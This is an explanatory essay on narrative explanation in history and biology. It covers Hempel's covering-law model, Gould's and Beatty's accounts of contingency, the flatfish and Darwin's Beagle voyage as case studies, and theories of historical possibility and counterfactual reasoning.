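# Narrative explanation of contingent historical outcomes, and what it implies for AI scenarios

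## Explaining by laws and explaining by telling what happened

A narrative explanation accounts for an outcome by recounting, in order, the connected events that led to it. Historians explain wars and revolutions this way, and scientists who study the past use narrative explanations too. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) uses the example of the Hawaiian Islands, which lie in a line with the biggest at the eastern end. The usual explanation is that the Pacific plate moved across a hot spot in the earth's mantle, and a series of undersea eruptions built one island after another. The youngest island is the biggest because it has had less time to erode.

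Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a story of what happened explains anything by itself, or only stands in for a more rigorous explanation that nobody has yet worked out. John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, holds that narrative is the right form for explaining outcomes that might not have happened, because a story can mark the points at which events could have gone another way. His claim concerns the past, but a scenario has a similar shape. It tells how the future could go as a sequence of connected events, and people thinking ahead about artificial intelligence now write many of them. Whether a scenario can do for the future what a history does for the past depends on what a history does, and the modern debate on that question began with a flat denial that telling a story is enough to explain an outcome.

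### Hempel's model

The denial came from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who argued in his 1942 article "The Function of General Laws in History" that historians, when they really explain something, do it just as physicists do. On this view, an explanation consists of statements about particular events or conditions at certain times and places, together with general laws. Evidence must support both reasonably well, and together they must logically imply that the event occurred. The Canadian philosopher William Dray (1957), in *Laws and Explanation in History*, called this the "covering law model", since to explain an event is to bring it under a law that covers it. Dray's name for the model stuck, though he thought the model a dangerous one for history.

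Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The particular conditions are that the car stood in the street until morning, the radiator was full of water with its lid screwed on tight, the temperature fell below freezing, and the metal could bear only so much pressure. The laws are that water freezes below 32°F at ordinary atmospheric pressure and that, in a closed space, its pressure rises as it freezes. With the quantities filled in, the crack follows from these conditions and laws, so someone who had all this information in advance could have predicted it.

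That last feature belongs to the model in general. Karl Popper, who claimed to have put the model forward first, in 1935, held that using a theory to predict an event is another aspect of using it to explain one. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, likewise wrote that an explanation lets us understand an event by showing that it "was to be expected". He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who had noticed while washing up that soap bubbles came out from under hot tumblers standing upside down on a plate, grew for a while, and then shrank back. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the glass warmed it and pushed out the soapy film, until everything cooled again. This explanation reads like a story, but Hempel argued that it depends on the gas laws. Without them, the warming of the air is merely something that happened before the bubbles grew,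 with nothing to connect the two. His argument is a challenge to storytellers because it implies that they need a law to say that one event led to another, and not only that it came first.

Only some true generalisations can explain their instances. Hempel imagined a school board whose members in 1964 were all bald. That generalisation does not explain why one of them, Harry Smith, is bald, and it gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were on the board. A law about gases does support such claims. It implies, for example, that the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. Hempel took this test, whether a generalisation supports claims about what would have happened, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and admitted that the notion of what would have happened is itself hard to analyse. So statements about things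 that never happened were part of the covering-law account from the start, though its defenders hoped that laws would support them.

Most history falls short of the model because historians rarely state laws. Hempel said they usually offer an "explanation sketch", "a more or less vague indication of the laws and initial conditions" that matter, which further research would have to fill out. He thought they leave laws unstated because some are too familiar to mention and others are hard to state precisely without making them false. In Popper's example of a familiar law, if we explain the first division of Poland in 1772 by saying that Poland could not resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria, we rely on the unstated law that, of two armies about equally well armed and led, one with a tremendous superiority in numbers always wins.

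The example is less helpful to the model than Popper supposed. His law may explain why Poland could not have won a war, but not why three rival powers agreed to act together or why they did so in 1772 instead of ten years earlier, which is what a historian would want to know. The blog post *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) argues more generally that the laws Hempel needed do not exist. People act out of self-interest, people follow charismatic leaders, and revolutions do not happen when the population is satisfied, but each of these generalizations is true only of some people some of the time, so none can support a deduction. The post concludes that historians do better to identify the mechanisms at work in a particular case, such as the ways protest movements form and spread, and to show how these combined to produce the outcome.

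A defender of Hempel can reply that a law may exist even if nobody has found it, and that Hempel also allowed statistical laws, which can have exceptions. This reply is fair as a matter of logic, but on this view historians have hardly ever explained anything in full. In the meantime, the model gives them little help in telling a good account from a bad one, beyond asking whether research could fill the gaps.

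### Following a story

Rejecting the model does not by itself show that stories explain. Some of Hempel's opponents held that history has its own way of understanding. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that a historian who has recovered the thought behind an action already understands the action, and that a law would add nothing. Michael Oakeshott instead looked for an account of change that left no gaps. Dray, who sympathized with these writers, conceded that few of them had argued as clearly as their opponents.

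In the 1950s and 1960s a group of philosophers developed the idea by studying narrative itself. W. B. Gallie began with how people follow a story. The reader does not deduce the ending and often could not have guessed it, but finds it acceptable in the light of what came before. Gallie thought historical understanding is of this kind, with explanations brought in where the reader would otherwise be unable to follow. Arthur Danto took the explanation of change as his model. Something is in one condition at the beginning and another at the end, and the middle of the story explains the change by relating what happened to it in between. Danto did not deny that general knowledge stands behind such a middle, but he and Gallie both opposed the idea that the story can be discarded once someone has extracted the laws. Louis Mink, also in the group, went furthest and called narrative form a "cognitive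 instrument", one of the basic means by which people make sense of the world.

Uebel (2017), in *Philosophy of History and History of Philosophy of Science*, observes that the turn to narrative freed historians but also put the objectivity of their findings in question. A false story can be as easy to follow as a true one. If being easy to follow were enough to explain events, a good novelist would explain them as well as a good historian. Hempel's model, whatever its faults, included a test that an explanation could fail.

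Nobody settled the matter at the time. Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, describes how the two camps grew further apart. Theorists of narrative lost interest in whether historical accounts were true or well supported, while philosophers trained in logic saw no logic in stories. By Roth's account, philosophers largely stopped discussing historical explanation in the 1970s. Some of the later work on it grew out of a dispute in biology.

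### Replaying the tape of life

Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, wrote *Wonderful Life* (1989) about the Burgess Shale, a bed of rock in British Columbia that preserves animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Many very different kinds of animal had arisen by then, but only a few lasted. One that lasted was *Pikaia*, the first known member of the group that includes vertebrates and possibly an ancestor of humans. Other kinds, such as *Opabinia* and *Anomalocaris*, left no descendants.

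Gould suspected that survival had been closer to a lottery among forms that were equally well adapted in their different ways. If the survivors had been better adapted, putting the same animals back into the same environments would produce the same winners every time. Gould proposed that if the tape of life were replayed from the same starting point, the descendants of *Opabinia* might dominate the earth and human beings might never exist. He did not deny that the actual result has an explanation, only that natural selection alone was sufficient to guarantee it.

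Nobody can run the experiment, as Gould admitted with regret, so it is a way of stating a claim, not evidence for one. Gould still drew a general lesson from it, that historical explanations take the form of narrative. In his formula, an outcome E arose because D came before it, preceded by C, B and A. If any of those earlier stages had been missing or different, E would not exist, or would exist only in a substantially altered form. This formula contains no law. Hempel's "because" rested on a deduction, while Gould's rests on what would have happened if an earlier stage had been different.

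### Two senses of contingency

Gould called this "contingency", and Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, showed that Gould used the word for two separate ideas. The first, from the replay experiment, is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Beatty called this the unpredictability version. The second, from the formula, is that different starting points lead to different outcomes, which he called the causal-dependence version. He later adopted terms that are easier to keep apart. An event is contingent per se if it might not have happened, even given what came before it. It is contingent upon an earlier event if it depends causally on that event, so that a different earlier event would have led to a different outcome.

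Causal dependence requires more than having causes, as Beatty shows with a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl. The marble would have rolled there from any starting point inside the lip, so you can't tell from its position where it started. Its final position has causes but is not contingent upon its starting point. If nothing disturbs the marble, its final position is also not contingent per se, because from any one starting point it can end up in only one place.

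Gould thought that evolution was not like the bowl. Whales and fish both lack legs, and it is clear enough why swimming animals do better without them. But whales descend from four-legged animals, so natural selection had different material to work on, and whales still have small remnants of a pelvis. What whales have become is contingent upon what their ancestors were. Contingency per se, in Gould's biology, comes from random mutation. Two populations that start out alike, in environments that are alike, may receive different mutations, or the same mutations in a different order, and an early difference can affect which later changes are useful.

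Some evolution looks somewhat like the marble. The biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged species with well-developed toe pads that creeps along twigs, and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground. To the extent that these types evolved separately on each island, habitat seems to have mattered more than ancestry. But the twig lizards of Cuba and Jamaica are different species, so how inevitable the outcome was also depends on how finely one describes it. The evolution of some short-legged twig lizard may have been close to inevitable, even though the evolution of a particular species was not.

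### A tree with two forks

Beatty sets out the two senses with a small branching diagram. After an event A, either B1 or B2 can happen, and if B1 happens, either C1 or C2 can follow. The actual sequence was A, then B1, then C1, and C1 is the outcome to explain. (These letters are not the stages in Gould's formula, where A to E all happened.) Each fork is a juncture, or turning point, where the sequence of events could have continued in more than one way.

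B1 is contingent per se because B2 might have happened instead. C1 is both contingent per se, because C2 might have followed B1 instead, and contingent upon B1, because the branch through B2 does not lead to C1.

Small changes to the tree show that either sense of contingency can apply without the other. If C2 was never possible and B2 would also have led to C1, then B1 is still contingent per se, but C1 comes about whichever way the first fork goes. If neither B2 nor C2 was possible, A leads to C1 without any fork. C1 is then not contingent per se given A, although it may still be contingent upon A if some other beginning would have led to a different outcome.

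The philosopher Eric Desjardins describes such cases with probabilities, and Ereshefsky and Turner assign numbers to the tree to illustrate his approach. If B1 has a probability of 0.5 after A, and C1 has a probability of 0.5 after B1, then the probability of C1 after A is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the probability of B1 were 0.2 instead, that of C1 would be 0.1. In this approach, causal dependence means that the probability of the outcome changes with what happened earlier. With the original numbers, the probability of C1 doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 once B1 has happened.

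Hempel's standard fits this tree badly. Even the statistical explanations he accepted were meant to show that the outcome was highly probable, and a person at A who knew every branch could not have shown that C1 was. Someone who tells the story in order can say what happened at each fork and what might have happened instead. In *What are narratives good for?* (2016), Beatty argued that narratives are especially good for such outcomes. He objected that Gould's formula, which records only what E was contingent upon, leaves out half of what makes an outcome contingent.

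## Beatty's argument that contingent outcomes call for narrative

People can tell almost anything as a story, so Beatty's starting question in *What are narratives good for?* is which events are worth narrating. He uses a thin notion of narrative, on which a narrative relates what happened, one event at a time. Theorists usually require more. Morgan and Wise (2017) report in *Narrative science and narrative knowing* that the literature distinguishes a narrative, which connects events, from a chronicle, which merely lists them in order. On Beatty's notion, a list of a marble's positions as it rolls down the side of a bowl is already a story, but not one worth telling. The linguist William Labov remarked that listeners respond to a pointless story with "So what?", and Beatty wants to know what keeps a history from getting that response.

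Beatty begins with the opposite case, a deterministic world, in which the laws of nature and the state of things at one time fix everything that happens afterwards. A reader who knew the laws and all the relevant initial conditions could infer whatever was going to happen at any later time. Beatty asks what value there would be in narrating events to that reader, and he clearly thinks there would be none. A covering-law explanation would leave a historian nothing to add.

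Beatty's argument combines a condition on the world with a condition on what the reader knows, and it is not obvious which matters. Ereshefsky and Turner object that people with incomplete knowledge would want stories even in a deterministic world. Beatty sometimes seems to agree that knowledge is what matters, as when he writes that "we need a narrative when we don't otherwise know what will happen next". Morgan and Wise consider the question of determinism unhelpful here.

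According to Beatty, there is little point in recounting the steps to an outcome if someone at the beginning who knew the general principles could have predicted it. A story can still reveal its ending first, as most histories do before going back to show how it came about.

### The argument in steps

Beatty did not number his premises, but one can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Recounting an event helps to explain an outcome only if the audience could not have derived the event from what had already happened, together with general principles.
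2. It helps only if the event was also consequential, so that the outcome would have been different without it.
3. If an outcome is contingent in both senses, the path to it runs through at least one juncture where something else could have happened and would have led elsewhere.
4. Earlier events and general principles do not settle which way things went at a juncture, so someone has to tell the audience.
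5. A narrative provides this information at the right place in the sequence, and the narrator can also mention what might have happened instead.
6. Narratives are therefore especially good for representing contingency and for explaining contingent outcomes.

An event can meet either of the first two conditions without the other. An army that attacks at dawn needs the sun to rise, but no historian explains a victory by the sunrise, because everybody could have predicted the sunrise. The exact shapes of the clouds that morning were unpredictable, but they probably made no difference to the outcome.

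Beatty's claim that narrative is "especially good" for explaining contingent outcomes leaves room for useful stories about predictable outcomes, and for other ways of explaining contingent ones. A branching diagram can show the same forks as a story, and for two forks it may well be enough. But a history that forks in two at ten successive points, whichever branches it takes, has 1,024 possible endings, and a complete diagram would consist almost entirely of things that never happened. Someone telling the story follows a single path and needs to mention only the ten branches that lead off it. Beatty describes narrative this way, as tracing "one path through a maze of alternative possibilities" and alluding to the others along the way.

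### What Gould's formula leaves out

The first two premises also explain Beatty's complaint about Gould's formula. The formula makes every stage consequential, as the second premise requires, but Gould does not add that the stages themselves might not have occurred.

A row of dominoes shows why the omission matters. The last domino falls because the one before it fell, and so on back to the first. If someone removes any domino, the last one stays standing, so the row fits Gould's formula. Yet anyone who sees the row and the first push knows how it will end, and a narrator who described the third domino knocking over the fourth would deserve Labov's "So what?". Gould's replay experiment supplied the missing part, but he left it out when he described historical explanation.

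Calling an outcome contingent has to mean more than that it might have gone differently, since that is true of almost anything. A 2023 blog post, *Spare thoughts on contingency*, gives the example of Woods Hole, a Massachusetts village known for its marine laboratories, where two streets are named after Chicago biologists. Nobody would suppose that these names were necessary, but the post argues that calling them contingent also draws attention to the particular series of details that had to line up. A change in any few of those details could have left the streets with other names.

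Beatty and Isabel Carrera combined the two ideas in the title of a 2011 article, "When What Had to Happen Was Not Bound to Happen". An earlier event had to happen for the outcome to occur, but it was not bound to happen, given what came before it. The two are easy to confuse because "it had to happen" can mean either in ordinary speech. A historian may show that the French Revolution required a financial crisis, and a reader may conclude that the crisis was inevitable. Gallie had warned against a similar confusion in his account of following a story. He thought the reader sees that a later event depended on an earlier one, not that the earlier event made the later one necessary.

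### How flatfish got both eyes on one side

Beatty applied both conditions to flatfish in "Narrative Solutions to a Common Evolutionary Problem", a chapter in a volume edited by Morgan, Hajek and Berry. Halibut, sole and turbot lie on one side on the sea floor and have both eyes on the side that faces up. An eye facing into the sand would be wasted, but explaining this eye placement by its usefulness treats the species like the marble in the bowl, as if natural selection would bring any ancestor to the same best arrangement whatever its history.

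The flatfish's eye was hard to explain by natural selection, which works by small steps that must each be an advantage. In 1871 the zoologist St George Jackson Mivart pointed out that if the lower eye of an ancestral flatfish had moved only slightly towards the top of the head, it would still have been in the sand. The first steps therefore looked useless or even harmful. In response, Darwin fell back on the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Young flatfish strain to look upwards with the lower eye, which shifts it slightly, and Darwin supposed that their offspring inherited the shift. In 1940 the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt suggested instead that a single mutation had moved the eye all at once.

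The behavior of some flatfish offers a more promising clue. Flounders sometimes prop themselves up on their fins, which raises their heads and helps them see and lunge at prey. If early flatfish already did this, the lower eye was out of the sand some of the time, and each slight shift in its position would have given it a better view. The order of events is crucial because lying flat made it useful to raise the head, and raising the head made it useful for the eye to move. Without the raised head, moving the eye would have brought no benefit and probably some harm.

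So the raised head satisfies both conditions. Nobody could have derived it from the fact that some fish had begun to lie on their sides, and the later movement of the eye depended on it. Natural selection is the general principle behind every step, but it does not provide the order of the steps. This illustrates Morgan and Wise's wider point that having a relevant theory is no substitute for a rich narrative, and that a good narrative may have a theory embedded in it.

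The example is less secure as history. Palaeontologists have found fossil flatfish with an eye part of the way round, but biologists still have no generally accepted account of how the earliest steps helped. Beatty's evidence that the raised head was unforeseeable is partly that generations of biologists puzzled over flatfish without thinking of it, which shows how little they knew, not that evolution could have gone another way. He has better evidence for the earlier step of lying flat, because groupers and many other predators live on the sea floor and never started lying flat.

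How far back such a story should go depends on what is puzzling. The biologist Gerd von Wahlert started further back, with ancestors that swam upright and slept on their sides, as some triggerfish and wrasses do now. This might explain how a fish could gradually come to live on its side, by staying in its resting position longer and longer after waking, but it does little to explain how the eye began to move.

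Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of flatfish, but they can start several populations from one strain of an organism, put them under the same new conditions and watch whether they evolve alike. Beatty and Desjardins studied the significance of such experiments in the project "Replaying Life's Tape" (2020–2025). *Historical Contingency & Biological Entanglement*, from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, describes the worry that if contingency makes the results impossible to reproduce, experimenters will only be collecting anecdotes. Desjardins and colleagues at the University of Münster conjecture that stricter standardisation is not helping, and suggest deliberately varying the background conditions, which might reduce the influence of contingency and make the findings apply more widely. Experimenters may therefore want to remove the contingency that gives historians something to narrate.

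### How a story shows a path not taken

The fifth premise claims only that a narrator can mention what might have happened. Many narrators don't, and there is an old view that good stories leave no room for accidents. Horowitz (2011, *Philosophy and Literature*) traces this view to Aristotle, who thought the parts of a plot should fit together so closely that moving or removing any one would disturb the whole. The Russian critic Boris Tomashevsky borrowed Chekhov's example that if someone beats a nail into a wall at the beginning of a story, the hero must hang himself on it at the end. If all stories worked like this, narrative would be a poor form for contingent events, because readers would learn to treat every detail as preparation for the ending.

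Beatty rejects that view, but it does describe some histories. *In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny, 2017) notes that narratives can present events as more or less contingent, and that an account of the origins of the First World War could stress the war's inevitability. Whether readers see the alternatives therefore depends on how the story is told.

Gary Saul Morson's *Narrative and Freedom* (1994) named different ways of narrating contingent events. His main examples come from Russian novels, but he also discusses Gould's *Wonderful Life*. One familiar device is foreshadowing, in which an author plants early signs of what is to come. Gibson's *In the Sideshadows* (2021) gives the example of Juliet, who says on first seeing Romeo that if he is married, her grave is likely to be her wedding bed. Audiences who know the play recognize its ending in the line. Morson accepts that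 foreshadowing can make great art but objects that it treats the future as something that has, in a sense, already happened.

Real life has no author to plant signs of what is coming, but historians sometimes find such signs afterwards. Morson called this backshadowing, and Michael André Bernstein criticized it in *Foregone Conclusions*, published the same year. Bernstein was concerned with accounts of Jewish life in Austria and Germany before the Holocaust, where the writer and reader know what followed and judge people of the time as though they should have known it too. He thought this was unfair to those people, who had faced many possible futures. It is also bad explanation, because the historian picks out the signs that pointed to what happened and ignores the ones that pointed elsewhere.

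Morson's alternative was sideshadowing, which lets the reader see an event together with what might have taken its place. In his words, it opens up a "middle realm of real possibilities" between what happened and what could not have happened. Gibson's modern example is Francis Spufford's novel *Light Perpetual*, in which a German V-2 rocket kills five children in London in 1944 and Spufford narrates the lives they might have had. But Morson wanted the unrealised possibilities to stay unrealised. He was troubled by Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Garden of Forking Paths", in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of time. He argued that if every choice is made somewhere, it makes no difference what anyone chooses here.

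Sideshadowing does not always make an outcome look fragile. In Morson's reading of *The Brothers Karamazov*, several sons wish for their father's death, and each wish makes the murder more likely. If the crime had not happened as it did, it probably would have happened another way, since many of the alternatives Dostoevsky shows also end in the father's death. The reader learns that the particular murder was contingent, but that the death depended less on any one son than the plot suggests.

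Gerald Prince, a theorist of narrative, studied the same phenomenon sentence by sentence. In 1988 he introduced the term "the disnarrated" for passages about what does not happen in a story but could have. For example, a character abandons a plan, fears an attack that never comes, or turns down an offer, or the narrator mentions that she might have caught the earlier train. Prince was interested in what makes a story worth telling, and *Gerald Prince and the Fascination of What Doesn't Happen* compares him to an engineer who built tiny narratives to test how well each one worked. His term is useful because readers can find disnarrated passages in the text. But a disnarrated event may not have been a serious possibility, since a character may be afraid of ghosts, and a narrator may mention a narrow escape only to keep people reading. The event is a sideshadow in Morson's sense only if it could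 really have happened.

### Darwin and the *Beagle*, told twice

Accounts of how Charles Darwin came to sail round the world on the survey ship HMS *Beagle* show how much the way a story is told can matter. The version below leaves out any alternatives to what happened. Darwin was the grandson of Erasmus Darwin, who had written about the evolution of species. He collected minerals and insects as a boy and beetles at Cambridge, where the botanist John Stevens Henslow became his friend and teacher. Alexander von Humboldt's account of his travels in South America made him long to see the tropics, and in the summer of 1831 he learned practical geology on a tour of Wales with Adam Sedgwick. When the *Beagle* needed a naturalist, Henslow recommended him. Darwin sailed in December 1831, and the voyage led him towards his theory of natural selection.

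All of this is true, but it leaves out the alternatives. Darwin was not the first choice. Henslow thought about going himself, and the place nearly went to Leonard Jenyns, a clergyman and naturalist who decided he could not leave his parish. Henslow's letter reached Darwin on 29 August. Darwin wanted to go, but his father thought it a wild scheme that would harm Darwin's prospects as a clergyman, and the next day Darwin wrote to decline. His father had added, though, that he would consent if any man of common sense advised it. Darwin went to stay with his uncle, Josiah Wedgwood, who thought he should go. Wedgwood answered the father's objections one by one in a letter and then drove Darwin home to Shrewsbury, where his father gave way. Even then the captain, Robert FitzRoy, had doubts. He believed he could judge character from a face, and Darwin later learned that FitzRoy had almost rejected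 him because of the shape of his nose.

Everything the first telling mentions as preparation for the voyage, from the beetles to the tour of Wales, was already true on 30 August, when Darwin turned the offer down. Those facts explain why he received an offer, but they cannot by themselves explain why he sailed. The first telling omits Wedgwood, who was a difference-maker, a factor that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. Darwin himself wrote in his autobiography that the voyage had determined his whole career, and yet had depended on "so small a circumstance" as his uncle's offer to drive him thirty miles.

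The second telling explains why Darwin was on the ship. It does not show that nobody else would have thought of natural selection if he had stayed at home, and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the idea independently by 1858. People may also exaggerate narrow escapes when they recall their lives, because narrow escapes make good stories. Darwin wrote the autobiography in 1876, and the story about his nose depends on his memory of what he had heard. The evidence for the refusal and Wedgwood's reply is stronger, because both men wrote their letters within two days of the offer.

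Letters of this kind are valuable because their writers did not know how things would turn out. *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency* applies a similar idea to the early history of molecular genetics. It draws on stories that scientists told when they believed they faced a juncture, which combined their past experience with what they expected to happen next. Such stories can be evidence that more than one path was open, though the scientists may have been mistaken about their options.

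Other sideshadows depend on a judgement made afterwards. Gibson quotes Deborah Birx, who had coordinated the White House response to the coronavirus, as saying in March 2021 that there was an excuse for the roughly 100,000 deaths in the first surge, but that the rest "could have been mitigated or decreased substantially". Her statement explains the later deaths by what officials and the public failed to do, and it also assigns blame. Turner and AboHamad (2023), in *Narrative Explanation and Non-Epistemic Value*, argue that values other than truth typically play a role on Beatty's account of narrative, and Birx's remark is a clear example. Someone with different views about who was responsible might have chosen a different alternative, such as an earlier vaccine. Birx's alternative is also harder to check than Darwin's refusal. The test Beatty proposed in 2017 is whether a possibility was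 open in the particular circumstances. Masks and distancing were available, but enough officials would also have had to order them, and enough people would have had to comply.

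## Which alternatives were really open

Anyone who wants to show that an outcome might not have happened has too many alternatives to choose from. Darwin would not have sailed on the *Beagle* if a meteorite had struck Shrewsbury in August 1831, if King William IV had forbidden naturalists to travel on naval ships, or if Darwin had woken up able to speak only Chinese. All of these are logically possible. If the absence of every such event helped to explain the voyage, the explanation would never end. We would also learn little about Darwin from it, since the absence of a meteorite explains equally well why everyone else in Shrewsbury survived the summer.

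Beatty addressed this problem in a 2017 article, "Narrative Possibility and Narrative Explanation". He argued that narratives explain by picking out difference-makers, and that the alternative circumstances must have been historically possible, not just logically possible or consistent with the laws of physics. In a manuscript that Ereshefsky and Turner quote, Beatty and two co-authors say that history matters to an outcome when events could historically have taken another course that would have ended differently. Beatty also calls such alternatives narratively possible. The condition is useful only to the extent that we can tell which alternatives meet it.

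### Possibilities on a tree

Beatty thinks of historical possibility in terms of branching time, an idea that logicians have developed since the 1950s. It represents time as a tree in which each moment has a single past and several possible futures, one of which will become actual. Logicians call a complete path from the foot of the trunk to the tip of a branch a history. An event is historically possible at a moment if at least one history passing through that moment includes the event later, and inevitable if all of them do.

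On this definition, a possible event can become impossible as time passes, but an impossible event can't become possible. If m′ comes after m, every history through m′ also passes through m, so the histories through m′ are a subset of those through m. When people say that an opportunity has opened up, it was therefore possible all along. In the middle of August 1831, some histories had Jenyns sailing on the *Beagle* as its naturalist. By the time the ship left Plymouth in December with Darwin on board, none did. So a claim that something could have happened is incomplete without a date when it was still possible.

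The tree rules out many idle alternatives, because every branch has to start from the way things actually were. No branch leads from the Darwin who read Henslow's letter to a Darwin who speaks only Chinese the next morning. The meteorite is ruled out too, as long as no rock was already on course for Shropshire. The royal ban is harder to exclude, because William IV could have tried to issue one on any day that summer, though he had no reason to. Branching time in its plain form only distinguishes what could happen from what could not, so it counts a ban that nobody had the slightest inclination to impose as possible, just like the refusal Darwin had already put in writing.

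Branching also helps with statements about what would have happened. Many philosophers follow David Lewis, who held that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. But it is hard to decide which respects of similarity count. Suppose someone bets on tails, the coin comes up heads, and he says he would have won if he had bet on heads. He is right only if the coin would still have come up heads, and a general notion of similarity between worlds does not clearly settle that. Placek and Müller (2007), in *Counterfactuals and historical possibility*, replaced similarity with an ordering they call comparative closeness, defined on a branching structure of events in space and time, and used it to analyse lost bets. Their logic is exact, but a historian using it still has to find out which branches there were.

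### Possibility as what the evidence allows

In *The Roles of Possibility and Mechanism in Narrative Explanation*, the philosopher Daniel Swaim (2018) argued that a narrative explanation has two chief components, a possibility space and a causal mechanism. The possibility space exists because the evidence we have now usually fits more than one sequence of past events. The mechanism gives us a reason to favour one sequence over the others, and Swaim says that without an adequate mechanism there is no explanation.

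The origin of life, one of his subjects, shows how this could work. Some researchers think that life began with molecules that copied themselves, and others that it began with self-sustaining cycles of chemical reactions. No direct traces survive that would let us decide between them. If chemists showed how the first self-copying molecules could have formed on the early Earth, that would be a reason to prefer the first account.

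"Mechanism" may suggest something that works the same way repeatedly, like a clock, but most turning points in history happen once. Stuart Glennan argued in *Ephemeral mechanisms and historical explanation* (2009) that "ephemeral and capricious" causal processes still count as mechanisms. By that broad definition, Wedgwood's answering a list of objections and driving his nephew home is a mechanism. But then almost any causal story has one, so requiring a mechanism rules out very little.

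Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, raises a bigger problem for the possibility space, objecting that in the historical sciences "alternative histories are only alternative hypotheses". Scientists in every field compare hypotheses that the evidence has not yet separated, so Swaim has found nothing peculiar to narrative. Her objection also shows that "possible" can mean either that the evidence doesn't rule something out or that it could have happened. If life did begin with self-copying molecules, then the theory of chemical cycles is a mistaken guess about the past, but that doesn't tell us whether life could have begun that way. Historians know that Darwin sailed in 1831, so his staying at home is no longer a hypothesis, but he could have stayed. If a fire had destroyed the letters from that August, more versions of the past would be compatible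 with the evidence, but Darwin would not have had any more options.

### Possibility as what a subject can do where it is

Swaim took a different approach in a later paper, *What Is Narrative Possibility?* (2021), which treats narrative possibility as an "ecological relation" between the central subject of a narrative and its environment. A central subject is the persisting thing whose changes the narrative follows, such as a person, a species or an island chain. What is possible for it depends on its own characteristics and its environment.

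Darwin's principle of divergence, which the paper takes up, is a good example. Darwin argued that the more a species' descendants differ in structure and habits, the more places in nature they can occupy. In the *Origin of Species* he imagined a four-legged carnivore that had become as numerous as its country could support. Its descendants could increase only by taking places held by other animals, some by hunting new prey, others by climbing trees or going into the water. The carnivore would have had fewer ways to change in a country without trees or lakes, and a different animal in the same country would have had other ways to change.

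Swaim contrasts this approach with two rivals, which he calls metaphysical and epistemological, and claims to save something from each. He prefers his own because he thinks it correctly identifies the possibilities that matter to narrative explanation, while the others do not. Beatty's branching time is metaphysical, since it makes possibility a feature of the world regardless of what anyone knows. The epistemological approach makes possibility depend on what we know, and Swaim's own earlier possibility space looks like a version of it. The burnt letters suggest that he is right to reject the epistemological approach.

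The case against the metaphysical approach is more mixed. If the world is deterministic, the tree has no branches, and every history that mentions a path not taken is mistaken about it. Farrell calls indeterminacy "a hard pill to swallow for many scientists", and notes that scientists who reject it still put forward narratives. If chance operates everywhere at the scale of atoms, there may be far too many branches, including some with royal bans on naturalists. So the approach seems to count either no alternatives or nearly all of them as open. Beatty could reply by drawing on Ereshefsky and Turner, who point out that a fair coin lands heads half the time even if countless tiny influences determine each toss. The tree could be drawn at that level of description, so that a toss branches into heads and tails whatever the atoms are doing. But then the branches depend on how one describes the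 events, which makes the approach less purely metaphysical.

Swaim's approach deals better with William IV, because nothing in the king's situation in 1831 gave him occasion to forbid anything of the kind. It is also compatible with determinism, since a beetle that never flies may still be able to fly. But an ability to do otherwise does not show that an event was contingent per se. Darwin was able to stay at home, and would have done so if Wedgwood had sided with Darwin's father, so the voyage was contingent upon Wedgwood's opinion. Darwin's abilities and surroundings do not show, however, whether he could have stayed at home with everything up to that day exactly as it was.

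### How historians and political scientists decide

Historians have mostly relied on rules of thumb without settling these matters. Max Weber set out an early one in a 1906 essay on the work of Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity. The historian imagines a situation with one factor removed or changed, then judges from the known facts and from general experience of how people behave whether the same outcome would still have been expected. If a different outcome was, in Weber's phrase, "objectively possible", the factor mattered. Weber applied this to the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians beat a Persian army in 490 BC. The Persians had ruled elsewhere through local priests, so a Persian victory might well have given Greece a priestly culture and cut short the one that produced Athenian drama and philosophy. By contrast, he argued that the shots fired in Berlin in March 1848 explain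 little if almost any incident would have set off the revolution.

We can use Weber's procedure to judge how much a factor mattered even if the factor could not really have been absent. For example, we could imagine Greece without the sea and get a good answer about how important the sea was. Beatty's condition would exclude this case, because there was never a point at which Greece might have lost its coast.

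Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, a chapter that first appeared in 1996, drew up six criteria for judging arguments about what would have happened:

1. The argument should say clearly what changes and what follows from it.
2. The principles that connect the change with its consequence should be compatible with one another and with the change itself.
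3. The change should disturb as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. The connecting principles should agree with well-established theory.
5. They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. They should have further implications that someone can check against the evidence.

Historians can easily propose an alternative that conflicts with the theory they use to work out its consequences. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the American economy of 1890 would have been only a little smaller without railways, and suggested that without them people might have developed motor vehicles sooner. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected that any theory of invention strong enough to support that suggestion would probably also imply that somebody would have invented the railway.

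The third criterion, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal rewrite rule, bears most directly on whether an alternative was open. They quote Tacitus, who believed that the Roman general Germanicus would have outdone Alexander the Great in military fame if he had lived to become emperor. Germanicus was heir to the emperor Tiberius when he fell ill and died in AD 19, so a history in which he recovers requires little rewriting. Tacitus had much less evidence for what Germanicus would have done as emperor.

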